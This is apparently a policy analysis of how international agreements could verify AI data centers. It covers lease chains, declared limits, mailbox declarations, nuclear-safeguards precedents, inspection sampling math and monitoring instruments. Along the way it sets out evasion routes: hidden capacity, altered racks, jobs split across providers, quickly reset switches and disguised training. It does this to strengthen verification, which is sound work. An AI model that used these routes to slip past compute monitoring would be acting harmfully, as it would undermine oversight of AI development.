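Negotiating an agreement quickly does not help if the duties under it fall on the wrong company. Suppose the cluster operator sells the 25,200 chips in Hall C to an investment fund, which leaves them in place and hires another company to run them. The government that signed the agreement is still bound by it, and the hardware description is still correct. But if domestic law assigned the duties to the old operator by name, the new company has no obligation to keep records or admit inspectors. The American chemical rules reduce this risk by assigning duties to roles, such as owner or occupant, instead of named companies.

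If the fund ships the chips abroad, the first country's total should fall by 25,200 and the second country's should rise by the same amount. Until both have reported, the inspectorate cannot tell a delivery in transit from a hidden cluster.

A sublease is harder. Tenant 3 rents 100 racks in Hall D to a reseller, which rents 20 of them to a startup. The operator's invoices mention only Tenant 3. The operator could cut off the startup by switching off those 20 racks, but it may not know that the startup exists. Inspectors could see the startup's records only if the lease, the reseller's contract and the startup's contract all included the duty to cooperate. If any of the three omits it, the agreement does not in practice reach the startup. The 1,440 chips in those racks could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eight days at 40% of their peak.

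If a data center has a foreign tenant, several governments may have a claim over it without any of them controlling it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many systems remotely. For example, a data center in Brazil might have an American operator and a Japanese tenant. Brazil could send inspectors into the building, the United States could give orders to the operator, and Japan could give orders to the tenant. But the training records may be in Tokyo, where Brazilian inspectors have no authority.

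This arrangement is common enough to matter. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, representing 48% of the investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, representing 36% of the investment. These are rough estimates because the data comes from public reports and ends in 2024.

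Richardson and colleagues see the foreign operators as a way for the United States to regulate chips that have already left the country. That is plausible when the operator's government wants to enforce the rule. If it doesn't, the host country may have signed an agreement it cannot fully carry out. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A foreign tenant therefore seems the most serious of these cases, because better paperwork at the site cannot create authority over a company elsewhere.

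### The case that site agreements fit

There are still few large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Writing 86 agreements would be a modest program compared with the IAEA's work at more than 1,300 sites. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. These companies could use the same standard text for most of their sites.

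Buildings and grid connections also change slowly enough for inspectors to follow. Adding 100 megawatts takes many months at most locations, and the work is often visible in satellite images. An agreement that covered only the address, the halls, the power supply and inspectors' access would need few amendments.

This case weakens as the rules extend to smaller sites. More than half of AI computing capacity is outside the 86 sites. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) counts construction at 831 data center sites, though many of them may not be for AI. The MIRI proposal would cover any group of chips above the capacity of 16 H100s, and negotiating a separate agreement for every such site would be unworkable.

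### The case that they do not

The objection that use changes is stronger, because it applies even when nothing physical at a site has changed. A rack can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. At 40% of its peak, Tenant 1's cluster in Halls A and B would reach the approval threshold in just over three minutes and the prohibited level in five and a half hours. A monthly report would arrive weeks too late to prevent a violation, and most inspectors would also arrive too late.

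How much this matters depends on the rule that the agreement is supposed to support.

| Rule | What has to stay current | Can a site agreement keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a site's power | Halls, grid connection, generators | Yes, in most cases |
| Limit on the number of chips | Inventory and expansions | Mostly, with monthly reports and spot checks |
| Limit on the size of one cluster | Cables and switch settings | Only if software cannot join clusters unnoticed |
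| Ban on certain users | Leases, subleases and customers | Only if the duties reach every company in the chain |
| Limit on training | Every large job | No, without separate monitoring of the chips |

Site documents still help with the last rule. Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying the jobs that a company declares and verifying that a known data center is running no others. For the second task, inspectors need a reliable total of the chip-hours available. Tenant 1's 50,400 chips provide about 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 30 million, inspectors can ask about the other 6 million or so.

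An honest company may have a large gap too. Salpekar and colleagues found that with ordinary methods, a job on 100,000 chips would make progress only 44% of the time and spend the rest recovering from failures. Their new method raises the share to 80%. The remaining 20% would still be more than enough to hide a small prohibited run, unless power meters or other instruments could show that the chips had been idle.

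The choice of limit may matter more than the quality of the site agreement. Baker and colleagues focus on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. An operator could start such a job minutes after an inspector leaves, but it would probably still be running at the next monthly visit. Tenant 1 could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in an afternoon and evening, so monthly visits could miss it. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit, so they want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until the chips have reliable built-in monitoring.

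## Ways to write agreements for data centers that change often

A site agreement needs fewer amendments if it describes the largest configuration the operator may run rather than the current one. It can also leave fast-changing facts to an annex that the operator updates on its own, or to daily records that inspectors check later. Standard terms help with the number of sites, and lease clauses help with the turnover of companies inside them.

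### Declared limits

The operator declares the largest configuration it intends to run, and inspectors check the building, power supply and chips against it. It sends a notice only before exceeding a declared limit. For the invented site, the limits might be 250 megawatts and 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Limiting operations is better than limiting the number of chips, because an operator could stay within a chip limit while replacing old chips with much faster ones.

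Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) contain a similar trigger. The operator of a nuclear facility would have to submit new design information if a change affected, among other things, the facility's design capacity or maximum inventory. The operator would send preliminary information as soon as it decided on the change, and the final design at least 200 days before starting work. Ordinary variation below the maximum would not trigger this duty.

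Declared limits require little paperwork, but they reveal how much the company expects to grow and give it a reason to ask for more than it needs. At the invented site, the gap between the limit and the present 2.5 × 10²⁰ is already equivalent to 20,000 chips. Agreements should therefore attach some burden to a generous limit. The nuclear rules attach a mild one, since the IAEA's ceiling on routine inspections can depend on a plant's maximum potential production as well as its actual stock and throughput. A plant built to run at twice its present rate can therefore receive more inspections. A data center agreement could similarly base the number of inspections, or a fee, on the declared limit.

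An operator might also understate the site's capacity. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) considers an enrichment plant whose operator has hidden 20% of its capacity and would need 19 days to make a significant quantity of undeclared low-enriched uranium. If the invented site hid the same share of its computing capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI proposal would ban training, in about 14 hours. Inspectors would have to verify the declared maximum before relying on it.

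Limits also let operators make changes below them without reporting it. If the largest permitted cluster were 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, to leave room for upgrades in Halls A and B, the operator could connect Halls C and D into a cluster of 1.24 × 10²⁰ without telling anyone.

### A stable agreement with a changing annex

An annex with notice rules can cover smaller changes to a data center. The main agreement sets the rules for access, confidentiality and disputes, while the annex lists the halls, chips and tenants. The OPCW's model agreements already let a state update a few attachments on its own.

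Under the additional protocol, states update most of their declarations by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, and report certain exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Nobody has to negotiate these updates, but the timetable is far too slow for a data center. The inspectorate might not learn of a change made on 1 January 2027 until 15 May 2028, 500 days later.

Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each government notified the other of many changes to its strategic forces within five days, which kept the records current between inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that commitments like those in START, to exchange data and not to interfere with remote sensing, could help outsiders monitor data centers. But event-based notices keep records current only while both governments are willing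 to send them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Some changes at a data center need advance notice. One way to choose them, based on the IAEA's essential equipment lists, is to include any change to what determines the site's capabilities. At the invented site, these would be new rooms for racks, new links between halls, and changes to the outside fiber lines or power feeds. The operator might give 30 days' notice of a new room and 24 hours' notice of a new link. Notice given five days after the link was made would arrive halfway through the life of the ten-day cluster in Halls C and D.

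The operator must not be able to reduce inspectors' access by editing the annex. If the operator adds Hall E to the annex, inspectors should automatically gain access to it. If the operator deletes a hall, inspectors should keep their access until they confirm the hall is empty.

This design requires the operator to submit a few more documents a year. It fails if the list is too narrow, for example if it names "cables" and the operator joins two halls with an optical switch. Negotiators could instead list any equipment or software setting that lets chips in different halls work on one job. Someone will eventually dispute what that includes, but such a dispute is better than a list that new technology makes irrelevant. The agreement also needs a consequence for failing to report a change. The IAEA treats an unreported change that matters for safeguards as a possible "anomaly", which can prevent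 it from reaching its usual conclusion about a state.

### Mailbox declarations

In a mailbox scheme, the operator enters its plant's data in a secure computer, the "mailbox", each day before it knows whether anyone will check the entries. Inspectors arrive on a random date and compare the entries with what is at the plant. The operator also agrees to keep newly declared items on site for a set time, so that it can't ship a falsely declared item before inspectors can check it.

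*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. Staff declared cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and finished fuel assemblies each day, and IAEA inspectors checked the declarations in eight random visits. The trial showed that the main elements of the scheme were practical at a large plant. The IAEA now uses mailboxes, where operators file such declarations, to support random inspections, but they do not replace the state's formal reports.

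Inspectors can visit less often if the operator holds items longer. For a medium-sized enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues calculated which combinations of inspection frequency and holding time would give inspectors a 50% chance of detecting a significant diversion within a year. With six inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days; with 18, 11 days would be enough. They preferred 10 to 14 inspections a year because operators would dislike longer holding times and the agency would dislike more travel.

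A cluster operator could automate the entries. Every night, its software would record the working racks, the switch settings, the chips assigned to each tenant and the serial numbers of replacements. The difficulty is that a cylinder can wait for an inspector, whereas a computing job ends. If an undeclared activity lasts *T* days and inspectors make *r* random visits a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the activity is roughly

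*1 − (1 − T/365)ʳ*

| Undeclared activity | Duration | Chance with 14 visits | Visits needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium production in the example from Boyer and colleagues | 19 days | 54% | 13 |
| Halls C and D joined | 10 days | 32% | 25 |
| Tenant 1 performs 10²⁴ operations | 5.5 hours | Under 1% | About 1,100 |

The uranium row uses a 351-day year because Boyer and colleagues assumed that nobody would cheat during the two-week annual inventory. All three rows depend on inspectors recognizing the activity when they see it.

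No inspectorate will visit a site 1,100 times a year, so evidence about each job has to be kept after the job ends. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes something like a mailbox for individual jobs. Devices on the network cables would record what the chips process. The company would keep the records and give the other side only their cryptographic hashes, which would reveal any later change to a record. Auditors could later choose records at random and have the company enter them in a secure system that discloses only what both sides agreed to.

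Suppose each record covers one hour and Tenant 1's run appears in six of them. Auditors who opened a random 10% of the month's records would have a 47% chance of opening at least one of the six. That is much higher than the inspectors' chance of arriving during the run, but it depends on recording devices that are not yet ready.

A mailbox does not show items the operator leaves undeclared, and the operator could remove them between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. Boyer and colleagues would use cameras, turned on when the agency announces the inspection, to catch anyone removing undeclared cylinders. In a data center, an independent recorder on the network switches would serve the same purpose.

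### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

The most relevant precedent for equipment that operators can reconnect is the 1983 agreement between governments on inspectors' access to centrifuge halls. An operator can rearrange cascades to produce weapons-grade uranium, a risk that changes at Fordow later highlighted, but the halls also contain valuable secrets. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

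In November 1980, the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands began negotiating safeguards for gas centrifuge enrichment plants with the IAEA and Euratom. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the problem as making safeguards credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators. The solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which operators agreed to admit inspectors to the cascade halls within two hours, either during an announced inspection or on a random date. For plants with capacities up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work (a measure of enrichment effort) a year, the parties expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them.

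The IAEA applies this approach to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. In the halls, inspectors can look at the equipment, measure radiation, take swipe samples and check seals. A two-hour delay is workable because pipework is hard to rearrange and uranium leaves particles behind. An optical switch can be reset quickly and leaves no residue, so a data center agreement that copied the two-hour rule would also need a record of the switch settings from the moment inspectors announced themselves. Jobs could keep running, but the operator should leave the links between halls unchanged until inspectors have read that record.

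*Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* notes that the approach was meant to apply equally to all holders of the technology. Equal treatment would matter to AI companies too, since none would want to be the only one showing inspectors its network.

The arrangement was designed to detect highly enriched uranium and the diversion of declared material, but it did not address undeclared feed, which was a serious gap. Boyer and colleagues wrote that by 2006 inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year, yet could not detect low-enriched uranium made from undeclared feed.

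### How many racks to check

The earlier calculation for missing racks also works for racks that the operator has altered, perhaps by removing chips or connecting them to another network. If 14 of the 1,390 racks are altered and inspectors choose 200 at random, the probability that they miss all 14 is

*(1,190/1,390) × (1,189/1,389) × … × (1,177/1,377) ≈ 0.11*

They therefore have an 89% chance of selecting at least one. The chance falls quickly if the operator alters fewer racks.

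| Altered racks | Chance of selecting at least one in a sample of 200 | Sample needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 89% | 211 |
| 7 | 66% | 390 |
| 3 | 37% | 745 |
| 1 | 14% | 1,251 |

The last column uses the IAEA's formula, *n = N(1 − β^(1/D))*, where *N* is the number of racks, *D* the number altered and *β* the accepted chance of missing them all. The agency calls a 90% chance of detection a high verification level and 50% a medium one.

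Repeated visits help if the alteration lasts. If inspectors drew a new sample of 200 racks on each of 14 visits in a year, they would have an 89% chance of selecting a single altered rack at least once.

Inspectors have to recognize an altered rack as well as select one. If they recognize it half the time, the 89% in the first row falls to about 65%. The operator in the previous section swaps one working chip in every rack for a broken one, so any sample will include altered racks, and the only difficulty is recognizing them. Inspectors could detect the swaps by counting broken chips. If the site has 25 failures a day and repairs take two days, a sample of 200 racks should contain about 7 broken chips, but this operator's sample would contain about 207.

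### Standard terms for a class of site

The parties can write one agreement with standard terms for a type of site, such as those with a single cluster operator and more than 10,000 chips. For each new site, they then add a short list of its halls, limits and instruments. The OPCW's model agreements work similarly.

Small modular reactors are a useful test because their designers hope to build many nearly identical units in factories. In Whitlock's generic example, the designer of a molten-salt reactor talks to the IAEA and the national authority before licensing. They agree on unattended instruments, remote data transmission and secure sharing of operating data, and the designer builds these into a prototype. If later units are copies, inspectors could presumably examine much of the design at the factory and concentrate at each site on what differs, such as the fuel store and the connections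 to other buildings.

The example ends with the prototype, so it does not show whether the terms would still suit later reactors. Whitlock also stresses that early cooperation does not replace a state's duty to provide design information. Standard terms can shorten a negotiation, but someone still has to describe and check each site.

AI racks are already built in factories, so a standard text could specify where to attach a power meter or network tap to a particular model. Most of the work would come at the start, when companies and governments would have to agree on terms before knowing every site the terms would cover. The terms would work badly at a site like Colossus 1, where the owner mixed several types of chip, and they would need revising for each new generation of racks. A trick for evading the terms at one site would probably work at others.

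### Duties that follow the lease

To keep an agreement in force when the companies at a data center change, a government could make inspection duties a condition of using the site. The building owner would write these duties into the operator's lease, the operator would write them into each tenant's contract, and tenants would have to do the same with their own customers. A company that bought the chips would also take on the duties. If a tenant refused inspectors, the operator could cut off its chips.

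The American chemical rules are a precedent for owners and occupants. For customers, the closest precedent is Executive Order 14110, which required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign clients. Ansari rates such "know your customer" checks as achievable in the near term. He also describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

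At 40% of its peak, a GB200 chip needs about 278,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the warning threshold were half that amount, the startup that rents 20 racks through a reseller would reach it after about four days. If the startup divided a 10²⁴-operation job equally among three providers, each would count only about 93,000 chip-hours and none would issue a warning. Providers would have to pool their counts to detect the job, and pooling would show a central body who was renting from whom.

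Legal fees are probably minor. Tenants may object more to letting their landlord act as a regulator, particularly if the landlord also sells competing AI services. A lease is also a weak tool against a foreign tenant that keeps its records abroad. The lease could require the tenant to keep a copy at the site, but inspectors would not know whether it was complete.

### Where paper needs instruments

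All five designs depend on someone noticing when a declaration is false. Inspectors can check a building and count racks themselves, but they need instruments to know how halls were connected on a given past day, and better instruments to know what the chips were doing.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and chip-hour records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
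| Power meters | Usable now for rough checks | They cannot identify the work |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Network taps | Under development | Hardware and analysis methods need more work |
| Compute meters inside chips | Research stage | No working prototype |

All the ratings except the one for network taps come from Ansari, who published them in April 2026. Classifiers have identified AI training across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, but an operator could try to disguise its training as other work. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that record operations and data transfers. The counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of chip metering against a determined cheater. He cites an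 estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to deploy widely. If work began now, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034.

Network taps could arrive sooner because they don't require new chips. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, thinks engineers could in principle build them from off-the-shelf parts. The goal is to deploy them in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. These targets come from a working draft that is open to corrections from experts. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They listed three open problems: suitable taps, software to analyze the traffic, and small computing clusters that both sides could trust. They also warned that monitoring on or around the chips could probably be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress.

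Cankaya considers totals too coarse for rules about which models a company may run, and would record every job instead. A limit on clusters needs only traffic meters, like those suggested for the outside fiber lines, on each link between halls.

The IAEA has a system that could be adapted to such meters. It compares the events an operator declares with those the agency's instruments record, and tells the operator when they match. The operator waits for this confirmation before taking a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a spent fuel container shut. A cluster operator could similarly wait for confirmation that its notice and the meters were in order before joining two halls. The agency also collects data on whether its instruments are working, so that it can investigate a failure or tampering early.

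Instruments produce false alarms too. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will not last if the parties treat every error as a violation, but it will not deter cheaters who can always blame a malfunction. The parties should therefore agree in advance how they will investigate mismatches.

### The invented site's agreement, redrafted

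The new agreement uses declared limits for the size of the site, an annex with prior notice for equipment that changes what the site can do, and a mailbox for changes that happen faster. The lease clause extends the duties to each company. Standard terms would supply the legal wording, but they make little difference at a single site.

| Part | Terms | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | Access to every hall from the day its first rack has power; confidentiality; disputes; duties for the owner, operator, tenants and their customers | The state and the inspectorate together |
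| Declared limits | 250 MW; 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second for the site; 1.4 × 10²⁰ for the largest cluster | The operator, with 30 days' notice |
| Listed equipment | New rooms and power feeds (30 days' notice); links between halls and outside lines (24 hours' notice) | The inspectorate can add items; removing one requires both sides |
| Daily entries | Working racks, switch settings, replacements and each tenant's chips | The operator files them and can add dated corrections, but cannot edit old entries |
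| Inspections | 14 random visits a year, with access to the halls within two hours | The inspectorate chooses the dates |
| Instruments | A power meter in each hall and a traffic meter on each link between halls | Both sides |

If the entries don't match the meter readings, the operator has two working days to explain. Inspectors then repeat the measurement with different equipment, and the inspectorate informs the governments only if the mismatch remains.

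The operator reports Hall E on 1 February 2027, when it decides to build it, and again by 2 August, 30 days before the racks start. The hall brings the site to 2.77 × 10²⁰ operations per second and 244 megawatts, within both limits, and inspectors can enter from the first day. Tenant 4 accepts the duties in its lease and appears in the daily entries from 1 July. On 31 July, the operator gives notice that it will connect Halls C and D the next day. The combined cluster is below the declared limit, so the inspectorate learns of it in advance only because links between halls are on the equipment list.

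In November, the operator installs the 50 newer racks in Hall B. If they are twice as fast as the old ones and use a quarter more power, the cluster in Halls A and B reaches 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations per second and the site reaches about 246 megawatts, so no notice is due. Failed chips and links appear only in the daily entries. The operator has sent three notices in the year, compared with 20 under the nuclear rules and 6 under the chemical ones.

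Hall E increases the inspectorate's work. Inspectors now need a sample of about 222 racks to keep their 89% chance of finding 14 altered ones. At ten minutes per rack, a team of three needs about two days per visit, or 84 person-days a year, compared with the IAEA's limit of 50 for a reactor. Inspecting all 86 sites in Epoch AI's data at this rate would take about 24 person-years, excluding travel, using the IAEA's definition of 300 inspection days per person-year.

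This agreement could support limits on the size of the site and its clusters. It could not enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, because Tenant 1 could finish such a run between two nightly entries without touching a link that requires notice. The parties could add network taps to the list of instruments once someone has shown that they work.
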